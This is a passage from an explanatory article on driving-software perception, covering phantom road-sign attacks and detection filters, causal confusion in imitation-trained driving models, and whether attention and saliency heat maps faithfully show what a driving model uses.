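A 2% error rate means the earlier version of the filter would dismiss 2% of real objects. That adds up to many mistakes because a car passes far more real signs than fake ones. If a fleet encountered a million real signs and 100 phantoms, the filter would catch about 98 of the phantoms but dismiss 20,000 of the real signs, or roughly 200 for each phantom caught.

If phantoms made up less than about 2% of everything the detector found, the filter would wrongly dismiss more real signs than it caught phantoms. This comparison treats missing a phantom and dismissing a real sign as equally serious, but driving through a real stop sign is usually even more dangerous than braking for a picture of one.

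In the published version, the system dismissed no real signs, but the researchers got this result by choosing a cut-off that produced it on their data. The system still caught 99.4% of the phantoms at that strict setting, which is the useful result. On new roads, it would probably dismiss some real signs at the same cut-off.

Finding no errors in a test of this size also doesn't rule out a small error rate. When no errors occur in a number of independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of trials. The test set had 5,108 images, so even if all of them had shown real signs, the true error rate could have been as high as 1 in 1,700, or nearly 600 real signs wrongly dismissed per million. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the images showed phantoms, and images from the same drive resemble each other.

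These figures don't apply to pedestrians either, because the team trained and tested the system on road signs. Context should be less useful for detecting people, since signs belong in a limited number of places but a person can turn up almost anywhere, including in front of a billboard. Depth should help more with people than with signs, because a real body is solid and a picture of one is flat. But a filter that wrongly dismissed 20 of every 1,000 real pedestrians would be unacceptable if the car ignored whatever the filter rejected. A safer design might slow the car gently for a doubtful object while collecting more frames.

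The checks would also have been less useful for Weedman's billboard than for a projection. Printed paper reflects light much as a real sign does, and its surface is smooth. A real stop sign is flat too, so depth is a weaker clue. The main remaining clue is context, but Jalopnik points out that relying on it is dangerous because a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real one standing in front of a billboard.

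The size of the picture might be a better clue, and the researchers list it among the properties a filter could use. A stop sign 3 metres wide on a billboard 120 metres away takes up as much of the camera image as an ordinary 75-centimetre sign 30 metres away. After the car moves forward 15 metres, the ordinary sign has doubled in apparent size, while the billboard sign has grown by only 14%. Software that compared the two frames could work out that the billboard sign was too large to be real. This check would fail for a picture printed at the normal size.

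Jalopnik suggests putting a machine-readable code on genuine traffic signs. This wouldn't help with pictures of people, but cars could use the code to detect pictures of signs, provided nobody copied the code. Every real sign would need a code before cars could safely ignore signs without one.

### Printed images and newer driving models

The Ben-Gurion results apply to Autopilot hardware and software from 2020 and earlier. Tesla has since dropped radar and adopted an end-to-end model, so the tests don't show how its current cars would respond. Without radar, the software has one less way to tell that a pictured person isn't there. But a network that processes video could learn to recognize a flat picture by the way it moves, if its training included enough examples.

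Researchers have also moved from projections to print, which works in daylight. *Phantom of the ADAS* used a projector or a screen, but *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a road sign in a printed advertisement so that a driver-assistance camera detects it and people don't notice. Any driver could see the sign on Weedman's billboard, but an investigator at the scene might not notice a hidden one, and would have to run the recorded images through the car's detector to find it.

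*PHANTOM* (2025) tests pictures drawn in distorted perspective to look like solid objects from an approaching car. In a driving simulator, the pictures misled object detectors at short range in every sunny or cloudy trial and in 50–100% of evening and night trials. They also misled detectors of different designs whose inner workings the researchers had not used to prepare the images. The study attributes this to features the detectors share, including edges and the arrangement of shapes.

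These tests extend the 2020 findings to printed images and a wider range of detectors, but a flat picture can fool a detector more easily in a simulator than on a road. Real paint fades, and a real car bounces and may carry a sensor that measures depth. The tests were also of object detectors, and an image that misleads a detector won't necessarily make an end-to-end model brake.

Models that process language may also be able to use the words on a sign as a cue. This could help with a billboard like Weedman's, where the wording makes clear that the sign is part of a public notice. It could also do harm if the model treated words meant for somebody else as an instruction to the car. A picture of a stop sign contains both a red octagon and the word "STOP", so braking for it wouldn't show which of them mattered. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the model's planned paths for the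 same billboard with the word removed, with the octagon removed, and with both removed.

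## The brake light on the dashboard: how a model trained by imitation learns the wrong cue

Driving software can brake for a billboard because a picture of a hazard looks like a hazard. A model trained by imitation can also learn to brake for something that looks nothing like a hazard. In this error, which researchers call causal confusion, the model responds to something that accompanies the cause of the driver's action instead of the cause itself.

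### Training by imitation

In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation training, developers split recorded drives into moments and pair the sensor data from each moment with what the driver did then. They train the network on most of these pairs and check it on the rest.

In that check, which engineers call an open-loop test, the network's input depends on the human driver's earlier actions, whereas once the network drives the car, its input depends on its own. If it lets the car drift toward the kerb, the next image may show a view that is rare in the recordings. A closed-loop test, in which the network drives a real or simulated car, can therefore expose faults that an open-loop test misses.

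### A light that predicts braking

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn from the same drives. One receives images of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded braking well. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is already on.

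A few invented frames show why training could favour the light as a cue. A pedestrian waits at the kerb, crosses and walks away. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. The last two columns show whether a simple rule predicts the driver's action.

| Frames | Pedestrian | Light | Driver | "Brake if a pedestrian is in view" | "Brake if the light is on" |
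|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not in view | Off | Drives | Right | Right |
| 2–4 | Waiting at the kerb | Off | Drives | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Steps into the road | Off | Brakes | Right | Wrong |
| 6–9 | Crossing | On | Brakes | Right | Right |
| 10 | On the far pavement | On | Drives | Wrong | Wrong |
| 11–12 | Not in view | Off | Drives | Right | Right |

The light rule is right in 10 of the 12 frames and the pedestrian rule in 8. A rule that used the pedestrian's position would get all 12 right, but to learn it the network has to find a person in the image and work out where the road begins. The light is always in the same few pixels. The light rule is also more accurate the longer the driver brakes, because it is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends.

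One of those two errors occurs in the frame where the driver starts to brake. When the network drives, the light is off as the pedestrian steps out, so the network doesn't brake. That keeps the light off, so the network never brakes.

### The structure behind the example

Let Hₜ stand for the pedestrian's position in frame *t*, Aₜ for the driver's action and Lₜ for the state of the brake light. Then Aₜ = f(Hₜ), because the driver responds to the pedestrian, and Lₜ = Aₜ₋₁, because the light shows the driver's action one frame earlier.

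The brake light predicts the driver's next action because both depend on the previous frame. If a pedestrian was in the road a tenth of a second ago, the driver braked and the light came on. She is very probably still in the road, so the driver brakes now too. Statisticians call the previous frame's state and action together a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even when neither causes the other.

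In the table, the driver brakes in 4 of the 5 frames with the light on (80%) and in 1 of the 7 with it off (14%). Suppose an experimenter rewires the light and switches it at will. The driver ignores it and brakes in 5 of the 12 frames (42%), whether the light is on or off. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(brake | light on) is 0.80, but P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.42, where "do" means somebody set the light on purpose. Imitation training fits the first kind of probability. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets every probability of the second kind right must have identified the true causes.

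*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the example with the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the brake light. This is a harder problem because, if the cameras can't detect the hazard, the correct cue is missing from the network's inputs. In the original version, the pedestrian is in the image, so the network could have learned to brake for her.

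Closer analysis of the recordings may not reveal the true causes either. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They had added the expert's previous action to the input. This action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, against 0.377 and 0.707 for the two true causes. The test measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, which would mean that none was a cause. The test fails because, under the task's physics, each state almost completely determines the next, so the present state adds little new information.

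### Choosing the causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' remedy therefore relies on interventions. It has four steps:

1. Split the input into separate factors. In a simple task these are numbers such as position and speed. For images, a second network compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, each of which should ideally capture one aspect of the scene.
2. Train a single network to work with any candidate set of causes. A candidate set is a row of ones and zeros, one for each factor. At each training step the software picks a row at random, sets the factors marked zero to zero, and gives the network what remains along with the row itself. The network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from those factors.
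3. Test the candidate sets. One way is to collect situations in which different sets lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do. The other is to let the network act with one set at a time and record its total score.
4. Keep the set that agrees best with the expert or scores highest.

The dashboard example has two factors and so four candidate sets: the pedestrian, the light, both or neither. The most useful frame to show the expert has a pedestrian in the road and the light off. The network brakes in that frame if it uses only the pedestrian and drives on if it uses only the light, so the expert's answer shows which of these two sets is right. In trial runs, the network that uses only the light would hit the pedestrian and lose points.

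With 30 factors, there are more than a billion possible sets, far too many to test each one. The researchers assume that each factor raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, estimate those amounts after every trial, and try the promising sets more often.

### What the experiments covered

De Haan and colleagues ran their own experiments on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the MountainCar task, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, not on road driving. The experts being imitated were programs, not people. As a stand-in for the dashboard light, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

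Networks with this extra information imitated the recordings almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of networks without it or never matched it. In Pong, they made smaller errors on held-out recordings than the other networks but scored lower in the game.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the remedy identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance after tens of trial runs, while a rival method needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. Asking the expert also helped, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, the usual method of this kind, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores. In the games, asking the expert didn't work, but trial runs restored the full score in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, compared with networks that used the same compressed images.

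The remedy depends on its first step, splitting the input into separate factors. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's three input numbers together, the score after 30 trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 questions to an expert fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). A street scene is much harder to split into clean factors than a game of Pong. Trial runs would also be dangerous on real roads, because some candidate sets of factors leave out the pedestrian, so developers would have to do them in a simulator.

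Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present a method that requires control over the state in which each run starts, but no expert to question and no score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards a true cause. But they tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simulated robot arm, so it too has yet to be tested on street driving.

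### Copying past motion

A developer can easily mask the dashboard, but the car's recent motion reveals the same information. That motion is much harder to remove, because two successive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down, and driving software needs more than one frame to measure how fast other vehicles are moving.

De Haan and colleagues' main evidence about driving comes from an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than networks that didn't, with an error score of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But when the networks drove, those with past positions covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the others. This pattern is what causal confusion would produce, although the spread between runs was wide and the comparison doesn't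 show which part of the history made the driving worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. For example, a recording might show a driver waiting at a red light and pulling away when it turns green. A network that repeats the previous action predicts the driver's action correctly in every frame except the one in which the driver pulls away, but if it controls the car, it will wait at the light forever.

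The experiments used six simulated robots, not cars. In all six tasks, the previous nine actions predicted the next one better for the imitators than for the expert. In Hopper, the prediction error for the imitators was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never moved from rest. The remedy was to train a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features, and to train the first network to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, because the right action is usually the same as the last one. The second network was therefore given the current action as well, which lets the first network keep whatever information the two actions share. This improved performance significantly across a range of the tasks.

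Waymo had run into the problem in its own driving model two years earlier. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) warn in *ChauffeurNet* that a network may learn to stop for a stop sign only if the car's past motion shows it already slowing down. Such a network would never stop for one when driving by itself. Their model received a simplified overhead map of the scene, with the car's past positions drawn as a trail of points. In half of the training examples they erased the trail, leaving only the current position, so the network had to predict the driver's next move from other cues.

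Bansal and colleagues then tested which cues the finished model used. They ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the model behaved correctly in all of them. These are real interventions and good evidence that the model was responding to the stop sign, though no failures in 20 scenarios is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The test also can't show that erasing the trail was responsible, because they used this method in every model they tested. De Haan and colleagues found that a similar method, hiding inputs at random, helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but less than using experiments to choose the causes.

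### Cars that stay stopped

The rule "brake if the light is on" has a second fault. Once the car has stopped, the light keeps the network braking, which keeps the light on. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same behaviour, which they call the inertia problem, in a network with no dashboard in view. It drove in the CARLA driving simulator using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the training recordings, a car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so the network learned to link low speed with not accelerating.

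A car with this fault may appear to be responding correctly to a pedestrian. If it has stopped for her, it will wait while she crosses, but its own zero speed may be keeping it there. An observer would notice the fault only when the car failed to move after she had gone.

When Codevilla and colleagues increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed put. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the same situations, including more waiting. Chance also affected how the car braked. Of two networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting points, one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it.

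To fix this, they made the network also estimate the car's speed from the image. This builds clues such as free space and traffic lights into its image features, so it relies less on the speed reading. The table gives the share of drives completed in an unfamiliar town and weather.

| Traffic | Without speed estimation | With speed estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
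| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The gain is large on empty roads and negligible in regular traffic. These figures count every kind of failure, so they don't measure the inertia problem alone. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars get stuck and say the method is not a final solution.

### Planning with the cameras blanked out

Later end-to-end models are much larger, and many also detect objects and map the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much one of these models, VAD, used its cameras. They replaced every camera image with a blank one and left the car's speed and other motion readings in place. VAD's object detection score fell to zero. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.37 to 0.46 metres.

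A network without cameras, given only the car's motion and a navigation command, predicted the car's path to within 0.35 metres. This is possible because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the recordings in the nuScenes collection, and carrying on as before is usually right in those cases.

Li and colleagues call the effect of blanking the cameras minor. That is true of the average distance from the driver's path, but the share of planned paths that hit something within three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%. VAD evidently did use its cameras in some of the scenes where they mattered most, which is hard to see in an average over thousands of easy moments. Li and colleagues also emphasize how strongly the path changed when they altered the speed reading; halving it moved the path 3.19 metres from the driver's. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the result with blank images,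 because a planner should produce a shorter path for a slower car.

The test used recorded drives, so VAD's plans had no effect on what happened next. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Baidu study, tested a different model in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and recorded a driving score out of 100, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

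| Input removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Past speed | 93.9 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Features from cameras and lidar | 51.7 |
| Traffic-light state | 49.7 |

When the researchers changed a green light to red in this model's input, it braked before the stop line, so it plainly wasn't copying its past speed. They had randomly masked inputs during training to prevent shortcuts, much as Waymo had, and the result suggests that this can work. But they don't report a version trained without masking for comparison, and the simulator supplied the state of the traffic lights directly, which makes the correct cue unusually easy to use.

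### How far the fault persists

Researchers still treated causal confusion as unsolved in 2025 and 2026. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) call it the most significant reason end-to-end models that do well on recordings drive worse in closed loop. They use the term more broadly, to include a network that learns from quirks of the driver's style or small steering errors. They train the model to follow the lane's centre line where it can and to keep clear of other road users' predicted positions, instead of copying the driver's exact path. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, their model outperformed earlier ones, with a mean success rate of 48.64%. A model can fail these tests for many reasons, so the remaining failures don't measure causal confusion.

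*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to the design of the models. The planner usually has direct access to the car's speed and other motion readings, so it can use them without interpreting the scene. The paper proposes a design with two branches, one of which plans from the scene without those readings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of human gaze to guide training, and *CausalVAD* (2026) builds causal interventions into training.

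*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. Its main example is a 2023 finding that a model can score well using only the car's motion and a navigation command. That finding is as much about easy test recordings as about the models, so the paper is better evidence that researchers worry about shortcut learning than of how often it occurs.

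This fault may be less of a problem in cars on the road than in these research models. Reinforcement learning in simulation now often follows imitation, and a model that braked only when it was already braking would hit things there and lose reward, as in de Haan and colleagues' trial runs. This training should remove the crudest forms of the fault, but it may not remove a habit that matters only in situations the simulator rarely produces.

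A developer could use two edited recordings to test whether a model brakes because of the car's past motion. In the first, a pedestrian steps into the road while the motion history shows the car holding a steady speed. In the second, the road is empty and the motion history shows the car braking. If the model plans to brake only in the second, it is using the car's past motion as its cue.

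## Heat maps that show where a driving model looks

If developers suspect that a model is copying the car's past motion, they can edit the motion history and see whether the planned path changes. Without a specific suspicion, they have thousands of details in the camera image to check, any of which could be the cue the model relies on. A heat map is meant to narrow the search by colouring the parts of the image that mattered most to the output.

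Researchers make these maps in two main ways. An attention map shows weights that the network computes and uses as it runs. A gradient-based saliency map shows the result of a separate calculation, which measures how sensitive a trained network's output is to each pixel. Both can show a bright patch over a pedestrian, but the patch helps an investigator only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the decision.

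### How an attention layer weights the image

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained an attention network on recorded driving and tested whether the bright regions on its maps affected the output. The study gives no direct evidence about braking, because the network predicted steering and they excluded frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre a second. A pedestrian standing on a crossing directly ahead should make a car brake but may not change its steering, in which case a faithful steering map would not highlight her.

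The software first shrinks each camera image to 80 by 160 pixels. Five layers of filters then turn the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and describe each cell with 64 numbers. The attention layer gives each cell *i* a score sᵢ, based on those numbers and on the network's memory of earlier frames. It converts the 200 scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₂₀₀))

The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.005. Before predicting the steering, the network multiplies each cell's 64 numbers by the cell's weight, so a cell with a weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

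A high weight is harder to interpret because the network may let a cell's contents through and then not use them. Kim and Canny explain that the attention layer has to pass along anything that could matter, such as trees and bushes in the part of the image where road signs usually appear.

### Blacking out one bright region at a time

To find out which bright regions mattered, Kim and Canny added a filter with five steps:

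1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 points at random, with more landing where the weights are higher.
3. Group the points that lie close together, both in the image and across successive frames, and discard stray points.
4. Draw an outline around each group, set every pixel inside it to zero, and run the network again.
5. Keep the region on the map if masking it makes the prediction worse, and otherwise remove it as spurious.

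The experiments used three collections of recordings from California, about 16 hours in all, mostly of highway driving in clear daytime weather. The table compares the average steering error on held-out recordings for two networks without attention and three versions with it.

| Recordings | Length | Spurious regions | Error without attention | Error with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 7 hours | 62% | 2.54–2.58° | 2.44–2.56° |
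| HCE, a Hyundai research centre | 1 hour | 58% | 1.27–1.57° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity | 8 hours | not reported | 4.12–4.15° | 4.15–4.19° |

Adding attention made little difference to accuracy. The differences in the table are small beside the spread of the errors within each test.

By this test, more than half of the bright regions in the unfiltered maps were not causes of the model's steering. The exact percentages are uncertain because Kim and Canny don't state how large an effect had to be to count. They also looked for a loss of accuracy, so a region that changed the steering without making it less accurate could count as spurious.

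Masking one region at a time can also miss redundant causes, as with the car described earlier that would stop for either a red light or a pedestrian. If the network can follow a lane by either its left or its right marking, masking only one may barely change the output, so the filter may discard both.

### What a gradient map computes

An attention map requires a network with an attention layer, but a gradient map requires only a network whose output can be differentiated with respect to its input. For an image x and an output score S, the gradient map gives each pixel xᵢ the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

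Suppose a simple network computes a braking score S = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of a patch containing a pedestrian in dark clothes and x₂ is the brightness of a patch of sky. If x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the score is 0.65.

| | Pedestrian patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The gradient map colours the pedestrian four times as strongly as the sky. Another common map, made by multiplying the gradient by the input, colours the sky more than twice as strongly as the pedestrian. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how a slight change in a patch's brightness would affect the score, and the second measures how much each patch adds to the score compared with a black patch. An investigator usually wants to know what the car would do if the pedestrian weren't there. Neither map shows this,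 because the empty road behind her is neither slightly brighter than she is nor black.

Gradients can also disappear when a network's confidence is near its maximum. If this network capped its score at 0.6, brightening either patch slightly would not change the score, and both gradients would be zero. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that fade in from black, then multiplying by each patch's brightness. It gives the pedestrian 0.18 and the sky 0.42, which add up to the score of 0.6.

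Grad-CAM, another widely used method, produces a coarser map. It weights each grid of features from a network's last layer of image filters by that grid's average gradient. It then adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values, so the result usually looks like a few soft blobs.

### Maps that barely change when the network is random

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

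Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. A bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original.

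The two-patch example shows why an outline can remain after the weights are randomized. Whatever random weights replace 2 and 0.5, the method multiplies the sky's weight by 0.9 and the pedestrian's by 0.1, so the bright sky will usually stand out. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. Such a map could outline a pedestrian even if she had no effect on the driving model's output.

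Defenders of these methods have answered in several ways. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) leaves out the multiplication by the input and finds that every method tested responds to randomised weights, provided the method doesn't alter the gradients. It adds that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods so that the outlines largely fade as the weights become random. Yona and Greenfeld accept the idea behind the test. But according to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), they showed in 2021 that its results depend on the data and that researchers shouldn't rely on it alone to compare methods.

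These replies show that some methods produce maps that depend on the network, but not that the maps rank regions correctly. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed, sometimes highlighted road edges that a driving model had never used.

### Attention that has little influence

Attention weights are part of a network's calculation, but they may not explain its predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using networks that classify text. In one negative film review, a network gave particular weight to the word "waste". When they substituted attention weights that favoured "was" and kept the rest of the network fixed, the prediction stayed the same. Across the film reviews they tested, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only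 about 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The first network combines each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so the numbers stored for "was" probably contain some information about "waste". Image networks also combine neighbouring information. Each cell in Kim and Canny's grid draws on an area of the image wider than the cell itself, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the cue lies in the pixels beneath it.

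Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from substituted weights. They point out that the original network never learned to produce those weights, and that Jain and Wallace found a new set for each text. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the differences were less extreme. The alternative weights also worked badly as a guide for a simpler network, which scored 0.700 on film reviews with them, 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights.

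"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that attention can provide one explanation of a model's output, but not necessarily the only one. That is a reasonable defence of attention maps as a source of ideas, but it doesn't help much in judging a car's braking, where the investigator needs to know whether the pedestrian changed the decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also propose replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the network performs just as well, its attention isn't worth interpreting. Kim and Canny didn't run that test, but their networks with no attention layer steered about as accurately as those with one. They present this as a good result because adding attention didn't reduce accuracy, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the attention weights contributed much to the steering. The masking test is therefore the more valuable part of their study.

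### Black patches and unfamiliar images

Masking also has a weakness, because a road scene with a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training recordings. If the network's output changes, the cause may be the loss of a cue or the unfamiliar patch itself.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%. The other 10% of pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the photographs, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

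In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found that blacking out squares of a picture pushed a classifier toward answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", even when the squares covered unimportant parts. A steering network might likewise respond to a black shape on the road as if it were an object. Some of the regions that Kim and Canny kept may have passed their test for this reason. But they counted no effect from most of the regions they blacked out, so the patches evidently didn't disrupt the network every time.

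Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining the network on masked images before measuring the loss of accuracy. In their tests, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation picked out important pixels no better than random selection. Retraining can show whether a mapping method generally finds useful information, but it produces a different network, and an investigator needs to know what the network in the car responded to.

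Jain and colleagues offer a remedy that leaves the network as it is. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, called tokens, so researchers can remove part of an image by leaving out its tokens. In the team's tests, a transformer often made the same prediction with large parts of the image missing. For driving, however, filling the gap with realistic background comes closer to the comparison an investigator wants, because a missing patch isn't the same as an empty road.

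### When the expected cue is missing from the map

In *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), Kim and Bansal at Waymo tried to make attention maps easier to read. They used ChauffeurNet, an earlier Waymo model that plans from a simplified overhead map instead of camera images. An ordinary attention layer produced vague maps that highlighted almost everything potentially relevant, and it made the planned paths less accurate.

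To force the network to be selective, the researchers compressed the information it attended to into a single short list of numbers. Because the road layout is hard to compress, they gave the planner direct access to it through a separate branch. The new heat maps highlighted fewer things, such as a stop sign or a car ahead, and the planned paths were slightly more accurate than ChauffeurNet's.

The maps also responded sensibly to changes in the scene. When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they changed a red light to green, attention moved to the vehicles ahead. These examples show how the edits affected the map, but establishing that the model used the stop sign would require deleting the sign and comparing the planned paths.

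In other examples, the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes at a junction, where a careful driver would look before turning. Kim and Bansal concede that the model may have ignored the lanes, or may have used them in a way that the attention map did not show. The second explanation is quite plausible because information about the road layout can reach the planner through the separate branch without passing through the attention layer.

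If the heat map stays dark over oncoming traffic because the model ignores that traffic, the model needs better training. If the model does use the traffic and the heat map fails to show it, retraining may fix nothing. Adding an oncoming car to the overhead map and running the planner again would help distinguish the two cases. If the planned path changes while the heat map stays dark, the problem is in the heat map.

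### How researchers use heat maps in 2025 and 2026

The studies from 2017 to 2020 used smaller networks than today's driving models. Many newer models are built from transformers, which have attention layers throughout, so researchers can display attention without adding anything to the model. Developers still use gradient maps too. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* describes Grad-CAM and similar methods as frequent additions to industrial driving software.

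Some recent papers still treat a sensible-looking map as proof. *MOJITO* (2026) shows attention covering the drivable area and roadside obstacles, and says this validates that the planner adapts its attention to the driving context. *Latent-WAM* (2026) makes a similar case with maps that concentrate on lane markings, while a baseline model's maps scatter over the background. Such maps are consistent with good driving, but a model can attend to a lane marking without using it. The maps in *MOJITO* also average attention over eight points on the planned path, which could hide a pedestrian who affects only one point.

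Numerical measures of attention, like heat maps, show where a model looks but not how much that affects its decisions. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) introduces one such measure, Attention Mass, which makes comparisons between models less subjective. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examines OmniDrive, a driving model that processes both language and images. In its final layer, the camera images received about 16% of the attention when the model was detecting objects but only 4% when it was planning. The study concludes that the planner relies heavily on text in its input. This may well be right, but a small share of attention can still have a large effect, so it made sense to use a causal probe as well.

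*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps alongside a combined F1 score of 48.73% for decisions and reasons. The paper interprets this score as the share of cases in which the model made the correct decision for the correct reason, but an F1 score balances wrong answers against missed ones and isn't a share of cases. A model can also output the correct reason without that reason having caused its decision.

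*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), whose examples include pedestrians, is more careful, saying that its attention maps illustrate "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions". *Smaller is Better* (2025) tests gradient maps on traffic-sign classifiers and finds that they are less faithful for normally trained networks than for networks with some connections removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the results of such tests vary with the size of the image pieces a researcher removes and with what replaces them.

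Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, provide a good example of testing attention on a current planner. Their model divides the images from three front cameras into 1,530 cells. They replaced the features in the 5% of cells with the most attention by the average features for the same camera, and measured how far the points on the planned path moved. They then repeated this with other cells:

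| Cells replaced | Average shift in the planned path |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |

Zhang and colleagues also replaced random cells, a control that Kim and Canny's study lacked. Replacing the most attended cells moved the planner's path about 11 times as far as replacing random ones, so attention in this model does identify places that affect the path. However, the test covered only 12 scenes, and Zhang and colleagues didn't choose them for pedestrians or braking.

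A cell's position also doesn't fully reveal what information the cell holds. The language model processes the images together with a text prompt that includes the car's recent motion, so a cell over the road could carry information about past speed. Zhang and colleagues trained a version without the motion history, and its driving scores barely changed, which suggests the planner didn't depend much on that history.

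Researchers could apply the test to braking by replacing the cells that cover a pedestrian and checking whether the planned path still has the car slowing down. Replacing the same number of road cells would serve as a control. If the car would still slow down with the pedestrian's cells replaced, neighbouring cells might also have held information about the pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian from the camera image before the network processes it would avoid that problem.

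## Removing one object from the image and running the model again

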